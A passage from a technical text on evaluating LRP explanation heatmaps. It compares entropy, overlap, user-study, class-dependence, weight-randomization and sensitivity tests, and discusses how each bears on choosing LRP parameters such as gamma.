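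In deep networks, intermediate gammas tend to score best on entropy, because LRP-0 scatters noise over the whole image and a very large gamma spreads relevance over wide areas, both of which raise the entropy. When Maeß and colleagues compared gamma values on 100 images per network, the median entropy was lowest at gamma = 0.30 for VGG-16 and at 0.10 for a small handwritten-digit classifier. They conclude that entropy is a fairly holistic measure of quality. However, they also use gamma = 0.3 as their example of a high setting, at which heatmaps may no longer separate one class's features from another's.

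Entropy can also miss noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. With very little smoothing, its heatmaps are clearly unstable, but Maeß and colleagues found that they had low entropy. The formula divides by the total relevance, so a few pixels with extremely strong noise make the noise elsewhere look negligible.

A simpler heatmap is not necessarily more faithful, either. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* measures simplicity with the Gini index and faithfulness with region perturbation. On a canonized VGG-16, Zennit's EpsilonPlus preset had a Gini index of 0.62 and the corresponding preset with alpha = 2 had a Gini index of 0.84 (higher is simpler), but both scored 0.39 on region perturbation. The study also found DenseNet heatmaps that were sparse but unfaithful, which a later section covers.

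Neither measure depends on where the relevance is. One hundred equally relevant pixels have an entropy of 4.61 whether they form a patch over a dog's eye or are scattered across the picture. The size of the compressed image file, which Bermúdez Schettino lists among the attempts at a universal measure, does depend on position, because smooth areas compress better than scattered dots. It also depends on the resolution, colours and file format, so the user has to keep these fixed. None of the three measures uses the network, so the earlier heatmap that marks the same spot in every photograph would score almost perfectly.

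### Overlap with a marked object

Most people expect an explanation of the class "dog" to highlight the dog, and overlap measures reward heatmaps that do. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, define two of them for heatmaps without negative values:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}, \qquad \text{Rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}$$

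Here *G* is the set of pixels in the object, *K* is the number of those pixels, and $P_K$ is the set of the *K* most relevant pixels in the image. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared composites with a similar measure, but used a box around the object instead of its exact outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top *K* pixels that lie on the object.

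The pointing game is a cruder measure that counts a heatmap as a hit if its most relevant pixel lies inside the box around the object. A common implementation also counts misses of up to 15 pixels as hits.

These measures can disagree even when everyone accepts the outline. Suppose an image has nine pixels, two of which belong to the object:

| Heatmap | Object pixels | Background pixels | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Pointing game |
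|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 and 3 | 1 each | 0.50 | **1.00** | Hit |
| Sparse | 6 and 0 | one with 2, the rest 0 | **0.75** | 0.50 | Hit |

The dense heatmap ranks both object pixels first, but half of its relevance is spread faintly over the background. The sparse heatmap has less of this faint background relevance but misses one of the two object pixels. Arras and colleagues say that neither of their measures requires a heatmap to match the whole surface of the object, unlike the older intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the heatmap and the marked region by the total area they cover. This is true of mass accuracy but only partly true of rank accuracy. If a network recognises dogs by their faces, most of the dog receives little relevance, and stray background pixels can then take places in the top *K*.

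Overlap between the heatmap and the object is misleading when the network relies on something else, as it did with the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Arras and colleagues mention a classifier that labels a green hillside without any sheep as a "herd of sheep", so a correct heatmap has no object to overlap. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. A heatmap that correctly marks the snow fails the pointing game and has a mass accuracy near zero.

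Arras and colleagues also note that always pointing at the centre scores well in the pointing game, and a fixed blob outscored real methods in the HiLRP study for the same reason. Arras and colleagues avoid both problems by using computer-generated scenes, described in the next section, in which the background carries no information.

### Judging whether a prediction is correct

An experiment with people doesn't need to assume that the network relies on the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people online who had no special training. Each participant saw photographs with the classifier ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. One group saw only this information. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation for all 30 scored questions.

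Two groups saw heatmaps that explained the classifier. One group's came from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, and the other's came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximize the class score. A third group saw heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the input image. A third of the input images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples.

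| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation or the training images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight a broad part of a dog's body without showing which feature matters. They also observed that explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels on adversarial dog images.

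These averages depend on the mix of images. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people reached 84.79% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.77% with a heatmap. Automatically accepting every prediction above a fixed confidence threshold gave 80.79%. On natural dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than this automatic rule, while people with training images did slightly better.

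The conspicuous-object heatmap is the most informative comparison for anyone tuning LRP. It contains no information about the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. People could therefore score well on this task just because a heatmap hinted where to look, without understanding the network.

The researchers also ran the experiment with 11 machine learning experts. The six who saw training images were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time. With groups this small, the difference is only suggestive.

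### Predicting what the model will do

Colin and colleagues chose a task that depends more directly on understanding the model. Participants first studied images with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw explanations. They then predicted the model's output for new images without any explanation, so that a heatmap could not reveal the answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's output, even when the model was wrong.

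The experiment had 1,150 participants and three scenarios: the biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a leaf classifier that is hard for non-experts to follow, and a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who had studied the same images without explanations, and combined the results of three rounds into a utility score. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

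| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Size of the gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | **1.00** |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Explanations helped most with the biased classifier. By the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. For this classifier, an overlap measure would give a correct heatmap a low score for marking the snow. On ImageNet, no method helped.

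The unrelated heatmap, which highlights whatever stands out in the picture, was of little or no use in any scenario. The prediction task is therefore a better test of understanding than judging whether a label is correct, a task in which a similar heatmap had helped about as much as Grad-CAM.

None of the methods in the table is a tuned version of LRP. The closest is gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in ReLU networks and had the lowest or joint lowest utility of the six real methods in the first two scenarios. In a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped three methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful to people. Both findings fit the usual argument for replacing LRP-0 with a less noisy rule, but neither helps to choose a value for gamma.

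In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested LRP with people in an online experiment that compared separate groups. The heatmaps helped participants learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images. For example, a participant may see that a network responds to wheels and still not know how it will classify a picture of a wheelbarrow. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single predictions.

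### Choosing between explanations

In another task, from the HIVE evaluation (Kim et al., 2022), participants see four predictions for an image, each with its own explanation, and choose the one they think is correct. If the explanations are informative, the one for the correct class should be more convincing than the others. For LRP, this task would test whether heatmaps for different classes differ in a way that people can see and use. Using LRP-alpha-beta in every layer is known to produce heatmaps that differ too little between classes.

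Colin and colleagues accept that this task shows how well explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but doubt that it can serve as a general test. They also object to simplifying some explanations to make the task easier, because complexity is one of the properties such a study should measure. The same objection would apply to a study that blurred LRP-0 heatmaps before comparing them with LRP-gamma heatmaps.

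### Automatic scores and human performance

Researchers would not need to run an experiment for every setting if an automatic score could predict the result. Nguyen and colleagues checked this for the pointing game, IoU and a third localization measure, using 150 correctly classified images from each collection. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap located the object poorly.

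This is good evidence that localization is a weak guide to usefulness, but the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured correlations. On average, only about two people judged each image with a given explanation, so the accuracy for any one image depended largely on chance. Such random errors push correlations towards zero.

Colin and colleagues compared their utility scores with measures of faithfulness and found that none of these measures predicted whether a method would be useful. Scores for how complex a heatmap is, and for how hard it is to identify the feature it marks, were better at predicting where methods failed. A very complex heatmap is probably hard to use, so high entropy is a reasonable warning sign, but the heatmap with the lowest entropy is not necessarily the most useful.

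These results are about differences between methods, and none of the experiments compares LRP settings. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues included LRP, and Alqaraawi and colleagues' results concern LRP heatmaps in general, not particular values of epsilon or gamma.

### The difficulty of tuning LRP with user studies

Colin and colleagues paid each participant \$1.40 for five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one method in one scenario with a group of 30 people cost about \$50. Testing the 64 LRP settings from the earlier example would cost about \$3,200 per scenario and require 1,920 people.

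Groups of 30 people are also too small to distinguish similar settings. In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, individual accuracies typically had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With that much variation and 30 people per group, a difference must be at least about 6 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The largest difference between any two kinds of heatmap in that experiment was 1.8 points, and two values of gamma usually produce more similar heatmaps than two different methods. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 1,000 people per setting.

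Showing each person several settings would require fewer participants, but people would use what they learn about the model from the first heatmaps when they see later ones. Colin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for allowing this and assign different people to each condition.

The best setting may also change with the task. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for exposing the biased classifier and the least useful of the real methods on the ImageNet failures. A coarse heatmap is enough to show that a model relies on snow instead of the wolf, but telling two dog breeds apart may depend on the shape of an ear. For LRP, this could mean a larger gamma for exposing bias and a smaller one for showing fine details, so a user has to decide what the heatmaps are for before testing them on people.

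Asking people which heatmap they prefer would be much quicker, but a person can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Colin and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it could lead the developer of the horse classifier to choose the heatmap that hides the copyright tag. Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations of the classifier tended to accept more of its predictions, and they cite a study of text classifiers in which people accepted more predictions, whether right or wrong. Choosing gamma by preference could therefore select the most persuasive heatmaps.

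All of this makes user studies more suitable for comparing two or three finalists that differ clearly than for searching through many settings.

### Channel pooling and colour scaling

Participants in such a study see a picture, and LRP produces only the numbers behind it. Someone still has to decide how to turn the numbers into colours. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, and LRP gives each of them its own relevance. Channel pooling combines the three scores into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this, because researchers have not agreed on a standard. Three common options can give very different results:

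| Pixel | Relevance of red, green and blue | Sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of squared positive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Pixel B is more relevant than pixel A if the user sums the channels, but less relevant under the other two options. If B were the only object pixel and A the only background pixel, the mass accuracy would be 0.75 with the sum, 0.25 with the largest absolute value and 0.23 with the squares. The rank accuracy would be 1 with the sum and 0 with the other two. Only the sum preserves conservation, so it is the natural choice for a user who wants the heatmap to add up to the explained score.

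Squaring can also raise an overlap score without changing the ranking of the pixels. In the nine-pixel example, squaring every value in the dense heatmap raises its mass accuracy from 0.50 to 0.78. Arras and colleagues found that poolings that use squares worked best for mass accuracy, and that taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy. They report each method with its best pooling, so their scores can be meaningfully compared with another study's only if that study pooled the channels in the same way.

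Colour scaling determines how strong a given relevance looks. Many programs give the full colour to the highest absolute value in each heatmap. In the small network, $x_3$ has a relevance of 0.5 for every gamma. With this scaling, it appears at 12.5% of full colour when gamma is 0 and at 31% when gamma is 1, only because the highest value drops from 4 to 1.6. A common scale would show $x_3$ at 12.5% in both heatmaps, but the strongest input in the heatmap for gamma 1 would reach only 40%, and the whole picture would look pale.

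Outliers make this worse. If one pixel has 1,000 times the relevance of any other, every other pixel gets at most 0.1% of the colour range and the heatmap looks blank. Bermúdez Schettino had a similar problem when numerical errors in an LRP implementation gave a few patches relevance several orders of magnitude higher than the rest. The patches were more or less visible depending on the plotting settings. Capping the colour scale at, say, the 99th percentile makes the rest of the heatmap visible, but it can hide errors in the calculation.

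People's understanding also depends on how a picture shows negative relevance. A picture that shows only positive values leaves out $x_2$ when gamma is 0 and shows it almost as strongly as $x_1$ when gamma is 1. Someone comparing the two pictures might conclude that LRP-0 assigned no relevance to $x_2$, when it assigned negative relevance, which means evidence against the output.

Anyone who compares LRP settings by eye or in a user study should use the same pooling, colour scale and treatment of negative values for every setting, and report all three. If a heatmap's only problem is that it is hard to read, a different colour scale is worth trying before a higher gamma, because changing the scale does not affect the relevance scores or the faithfulness results based on them.

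## Checking explanations against known answers, other classes and altered models

Some heatmap errors are clear however one defines relevance. A heatmap may assign relevance to a blank background, look identical for "cat" and "dog", or stay the same after someone replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. Researchers have built tests for each of these errors, and a user can discard an LRP setting that clearly fails one. But the setting with the best score may not explain the network best.

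### Images with known answers

Researchers who generate their own images can decide where the evidence is. Arras and colleagues did so for CLEVR-XAI, a collection of 10,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows three to ten solid objects on a plain grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. A network has to answer questions about the scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The researchers rendered each scene a second time, with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, to find out which pixels belong to which object.

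Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns one object, and its pixels form the mask that a heatmap should highlight. The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparison or position, and the right mask for them is debatable. For example, counting the objects to the left of a grey cube requires finding the cube, then the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore made three masks for each complex question. The narrowest contains only objects that the question singles out, in this example the cube. A wider one adds the last set of objects selected before the answer, and the widest adds every object selected at any step.

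They tested a network with 12 layers that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Mass accuracy and rank accuracy, the overlap measures from the previous section, gave these results on the correctly answered simple questions:

| LRP setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Alpha = 1 in the hidden layers, $z^B$-rule at the input | Mass 0.85, rank 0.72 |
| Alpha = 1 in every layer | Mass 0.80, rank 0.69 |
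| LRP-epsilon in the last three layers, alpha = 1 in the other hidden layers, $z^B$-rule at the input | Level with the best setting or slightly worse |
| LRP-epsilon in all fully connected layers, alpha = 1 in the convolutional layers | Consistently worse |
| LRP-epsilon in every layer | Very poor |

Epsilon was 0.001 throughout, and merging batch normalization into neighbouring layers did not help. The researchers picked the best setting and channel pooling on the same questions they report scores for, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. They kept the chosen setting for the complex questions, where it still reached a mass accuracy of 0.82 with the narrowest mask.

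This ranking of the rules is surprising because Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found that composites locate objects in photographs better than alpha = 1 in every layer. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) report results that conflict with CLEVR-XAI even more sharply. They studied graph neural networks, which take in a set of linked nodes, such as interacting genes. They planted four kinds of signal in small artificial graphs: a single decisive node (the "needle"), a hub with its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes (a "pathway"), and a chain of five nodes along which the signal grows (a "cascade").

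| Planted signal | Rules | Top-ranked node is a planted one | Share of relevance on planted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, pathway or cascade | LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma | 1.0 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Hub, pathway or cascade | LRP-alpha-beta, $z^+$ | 0.60–0.64 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Needle | All four | 0.27–0.33 | 0.17–0.23 |

The $z^+$-rule is the same as alpha = 1, beta = 0. It was the best choice for hidden layers in CLEVR-XAI but one of the two worst here, while LRP-epsilon did poorly in CLEVR-XAI and well here. A ranking from one known-answer test is therefore weak evidence for the ranking on another architecture.

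Sparse signals do seem harder for LRP, but the low needle scores of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.125 for picking one of the eight nodes at random, probably reflect both the explanation's errors and the network's. The network classified only about 80% of the needle graphs correctly, so it may not have learned to rely on the needle alone. In a separate experiment in the same study, where the needle network made no errors, LRP-epsilon ranked the needle first in 70% of cases, while the plain gradient did so every time.

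### Whether the network takes the intended route

The known answer is based on the task, but a network may solve the task in some other way. Arras and colleagues note that shadows could help a network recognise shapes, but they lie outside the objects' masks. A network might also use the empty space around an object, though Arras and colleagues made this harder by letting objects overlap often.

Their best reply is a test on questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The mass accuracy of LRP on these questions was 0.87, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions. They conclude that the network mainly relies on the object being asked about, whatever the question. This is plausible, though the argument depends partly on the heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to test. The best choice of rules was also less clear on the colour questions, where the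 composite with LRP-epsilon in the last three layers matched alpha = 1 in all hidden layers.

A network can solve the task as intended and still use evidence from more than one object. To find the "tiny" sphere, it may compare the sphere with its neighbours, and some relevance on the neighbours would then be correct. Arras and colleagues also found that mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network's confidence in its answer was very high, and they suggest that a less confident network may be using several objects. If so, the ideal score is below 1, but its exact value is unknown.

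The graph experiment has a similar gap. All five nodes of a pathway rise or fall together, so a network could classify every graph from two of them. A heatmap that marks those two and one that marks all five would get the same score, because both put all their relevance on planted nodes, but only the first would be faithful. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, pasted handwritten digits onto randomly assigned photographs so that the background could not reveal the digit. This design also leaves open which strokes of the digit the network uses.

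The most dependable part of CLEVR-XAI for tuning LRP is therefore its least demanding test, which checks only whether relevance falls on any object rather than on the uninformative background. The best LRP setting put 96% of its relevance on objects, compared with 56% for gradient times input. A gap that large is a good reason to reject a method, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.85 on the target object is a much weaker reason to prefer one setting to another.

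### The random logit test

The random logit test needs no special images. The tester computes one heatmap for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measures how similar they are:

$$\text{similarity}\big(R^{(c)},\, R^{(c')}\big), \qquad c' \neq c \text{ drawn at random}$$

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran this test on 200 ImageNet photographs. They measured similarity with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. LRP with alpha = 1 in every layer and several related methods scored very close to 1, while the methods that passed scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

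The fur, snout and ears example showed how alpha = 1 can blur two classes in a single layer. Sixt and colleagues explain why the problem gets worse with depth. Alpha = 1 discards negative contributions, so each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Once the product is close to rank one, the choice of class can change the heatmap's strength or flip its sign, but not change its pattern.

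A chain of identical small layers makes this concrete and shows what it means for LRP-gamma. Each layer has two neurons, A and B. A receives contributions of 2 and 1 from the two neurons below, and B receives −1 and 2. For one class all the relevance starts on A, and for another class it all starts on B. Both contributions to A are positive, so it always passes down two thirds and one third. The shares that B passes down depend on gamma, and with them the gap between the two heatmaps, measured on the first neuron of each layer:

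| Gamma | Shares passed down by B | Change of the gap per layer | Gap after 10 layers (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 2 | × 1.67 | 165 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 and 1.67 | × 1.33 | 18 |
| 1 | −0.33 and 1.33 | × 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.05 and 1.05 | × 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Infinity (alpha = 1) | 0 and 1 | × 0.67 | 0.02 |

The total relevance is 1 in every case, so a gap of 0.02 means the two classes have almost the same heatmap. A gap of 165 means huge positive and negative values cancel, which is the noise seen with LRP-0. Gamma therefore controls both problems, and a large finite gamma behaves much like an infinite one. The turning point at gamma = 1 is specific to this example. In a real network, it depends on the weights, the input and the number of layers.

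Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-gamma, but their results for LRP-alpha-beta are consistent with this. They measured the loss directly by starting the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and tracking the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. With alpha = 2 and beta = 1, the vectors still became nearly parallel. With alpha = 5 and beta = 4, their directions stayed further apart in VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy.

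### Class dependence in composites

Composites use LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon near the output to avoid this problem, but Sixt and colleagues found that they only partly succeed. In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers kept the classes distinct, but the convolutional layers below them used LRP-alpha-beta and lost information again. Changing the class could then make whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but it could not change the fine detail inside them. In ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the composite did not prevent the loss. Zennit's EpsilonPlus preset uses this combination of rules, so someone who applies it to a ResNet should run the random logit test before interpreting differences between classes.

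Arras and colleagues replied that they saw no harm from this effect in their 12-layer network. Its heatmaps highlighted different objects for different questions, even with alpha = 1 in all hidden layers. They suggested the effect may matter mainly in very deep networks, but Sixt and colleagues had observed strong convergence in a six-layer network. The two findings are compatible because the question is an input to the CLEVR network. A new question changes the activations, which LRP uses to divide relevance, so the heatmap can change with the question even if the choice of output neuron makes little difference. Comparing heatmaps for the answers "red" and "blue" to the same question would test class dependence more directly.

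It is harder to say how similar two heatmaps should be. In the example with fur, snout and ears, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.10 with LRP-0 and 0.72 with alpha = 1. The lower value is better here because the snout and the ears do count in opposite directions. But the fur supports both classes, so a method that removed it from one heatmap would lower the similarity by introducing an error. Arras and colleagues add that an ordinary image classifier processes a picture in much the same way for every class until the last layer. They consider sharp separation of classes a slightly overstated goal for such networks.

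Random noise generated separately for each class would also score very well, so a similarity of 0.4 is not necessarily better than 0.6. The test is still good at exposing heatmaps that are almost identical for unrelated classes. Two breeds of terrier share more evidence than a terrier and a teapot, so anyone comparing settings should use the same pairs of classes for each.

### Randomizing the network's weights

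Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the network instead of the class. Their parameter randomization test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. The cascading version randomizes one layer after another, from the output down to the input. The independent version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained. If a heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned, so it would be useless for finding a fault in the network.

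They ran the cascading test on a large ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change even after they had randomized the whole network. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of this result, the unchanged heatmaps after randomization of the early layers, to a programming error. The Guided Backprop heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no trained network, which explains how they could look convincing.

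With gradient times input, the method closest to LRP-0, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute relevance also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed relevance lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The same difference can arise in the three-input network. If randomization changed both output weights from 1 to −1, the LRP-0 heatmap would change from (4, −1, 0.5) to (−4, 1, −0.5). This would reverse the signed ranking but leave the absolute ranking unchanged. The signed comparison is fairer because the sign carries meaning in LRP.

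Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of those labels. An explanation that depends on the link between images and labels should look different for such a network. In the gradient-times-input heatmap, the signs changed but the shape of the digit was still easy to see, and an analyst could have mistaken the heatmap for a legitimate one.

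Sixt and colleagues extended the cascading test to LRP. On VGG-16, the rules that had failed the random logit test also failed this one, with similarities close to 1 even when convolutional layers were randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole heatmap, so they also compared the inverted version and kept the higher similarity.

### Why a lower similarity is not always better

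In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the weights are randomized. Several of them had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, though their main arguments can be checked independently.

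They began with a conflict between two tests. In the first, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the predictions of three modern networks fell. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the second, the randomization test, the order was roughly reversed.

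Part of the explanation lies in the formula for SSIM. For two patches A and B, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = m \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where *m* compares the average values of the two patches and is at most 1, and *c* is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the fraction, and so the whole product, almost zero. Pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score, and the noisier of two methods has an advantage over the other. For LRP this means that a user who chose gamma to minimize the similarity would tend to end up near LRP-0.

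The other part concerns the network, because cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, no random layer above them can make it relevant. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest five times, and computed heatmaps with a gamma that fell from 1 in the lower layers to 0.01 in the upper ones. Each time, lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant while faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, as they should with a faithful method.

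Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights that receives one group of strong activations and one group of weak ones, with every strong activation at least *K* times as large as any weak one. The probability that the weak group contributes more than a positive contribution from the strong group is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

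where $n$ is the number of activations in each group. For *K* = 5 and groups of equal size, this is about 6%. If there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones, it rises to 35%, so the effect depends on strong activations not being too rare.

Randomizing a layer may barely change the output of a network with skip connections, which carry activations past the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP heatmap also stayed almost the same, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. It would be wrong to penalize LRP for this, since the heatmap correctly reflected how little the output had changed.

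These arguments explain why a good heatmap keeps some similarity after randomization, but they do not justify rules whose heatmaps stay practically identical when the randomization is severe. They also do not explain the random logit results, which involve no random weights. The conflict with the blurring test is weaker evidence because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, that test has the weaknesses of all removal tests. They recommend using randomization as a pass-or-fail test and not ranking the methods that pass, which is also sound advice for comparing values of gamma.

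### Revised versions of the randomization test

Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test by comparing only the pixels that the intact lower layers respond to, or by removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both repairs depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply equally to every network. Binder and colleagues also expect randomization from the input upwards to give different results, because it destroys the strong activations that cause much of the remaining similarity.

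*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that sanity check results depend on the data. It replaces ordinary photographs with designed images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learns to name the digit in a picture and another to name the shape next to it. Heatmaps for the two networks should mark different objects, and both should differ from those for a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. This suggests that Guided Backprop failed earlier checks partly because the photographs contained one dominant object, which a method can highlight without using the upper layers.

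*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) still found a divide on images between methods that leave the gradient unchanged, all of which reacted to randomization, and methods that modify it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the methods that modify the gradient show which input information the network used, not how much each input contributed. If so, such a heatmap can be informative, but its values can't be read as the shares of the class score that LRP is meant to provide.

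The original test is still used despite the criticism. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it from the deepest layer down and reports the correlation of absolute ranks, the version that ignores the sign.

### Small changes to the input

The tests so far look for heatmaps that fail to change. Sensitivity measures look for heatmaps that change too much. If a photograph gets slightly noisier and the network's score stays the same, its explanation should stay roughly the same too. Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed infidelity, measure this by the largest change in the heatmap within a small distance *r* of the input:

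$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big\|R(x+\delta) - R(x)\big\|, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\| \le r}\, \big\|R(x+\delta) - R(x)\big\|$$

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean. Testers estimate both from random perturbations, as *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* describes. The estimated maximum can only rise as they draw more perturbations, so two estimates of it are comparable only if they use the same number of draws and the same radius.

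In the three-input network, $h_1$ switches off when $x_1$ falls below 0.75. Lowering $x_1$ from 0.76 to 0.74 changes the output only from 2.54 to 2.50, but the effect on the heatmap depends heavily on gamma:

| Gamma | Heatmap at $x_1 = 0.76$ | Heatmap at $x_1 = 0.74$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.04, −1, 0.5 | 0, 2, 0.5 | 4.27 |
| 1 | 0.08, 1.96, 0.5 | 0, 2, 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Infinity | 0.04, 2, 0.5 | 0, 2, 0.5 | 0.04 |

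The jump under LRP-0 is a weakness if the explanation is meant to show what produced the score, since the score hardly moved. The jump may not show up in the average sensitivity, because few random perturbations cross the threshold, but it will show up in the maximum if enough are sampled.

Settings can also score well on this measure for the wrong reasons. A constant heatmap has a sensitivity of zero, and infinite gamma does better than gamma = 1 here, although it is the setting most likely to lose the explained class. A very large epsilon would also do well because it absorbs nearly all the relevance, leaving almost nothing to vary. Dividing the change by the size of the original heatmap fixes the problem with epsilon but not the other two.

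Explanations can become much more stable while becoming only slightly more faithful. Bykov and colleagues averaged gradients over slightly altered copies of both the input and the network's weights. Compared with the plain gradient, this lowered maximum sensitivity from 0.076 to 0.015 but raised faithfulness correlation only from 0.34 to 0.37.

A stable heatmap can be wrong. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network switch from "dog" to "cat", and an explanation of the winning class that stayed the same would not show the switch. The heatmap should also change if the class stays the same but the network starts to rely on different evidence for it. A tester can avoid the more obvious cases by counting only perturbations that leave the explained score nearly unchanged. But the network may still reach that score in a new way, so a moderately sensitive setting may be more faithful than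 a more stable one.

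## Searching for parameter values with metrics

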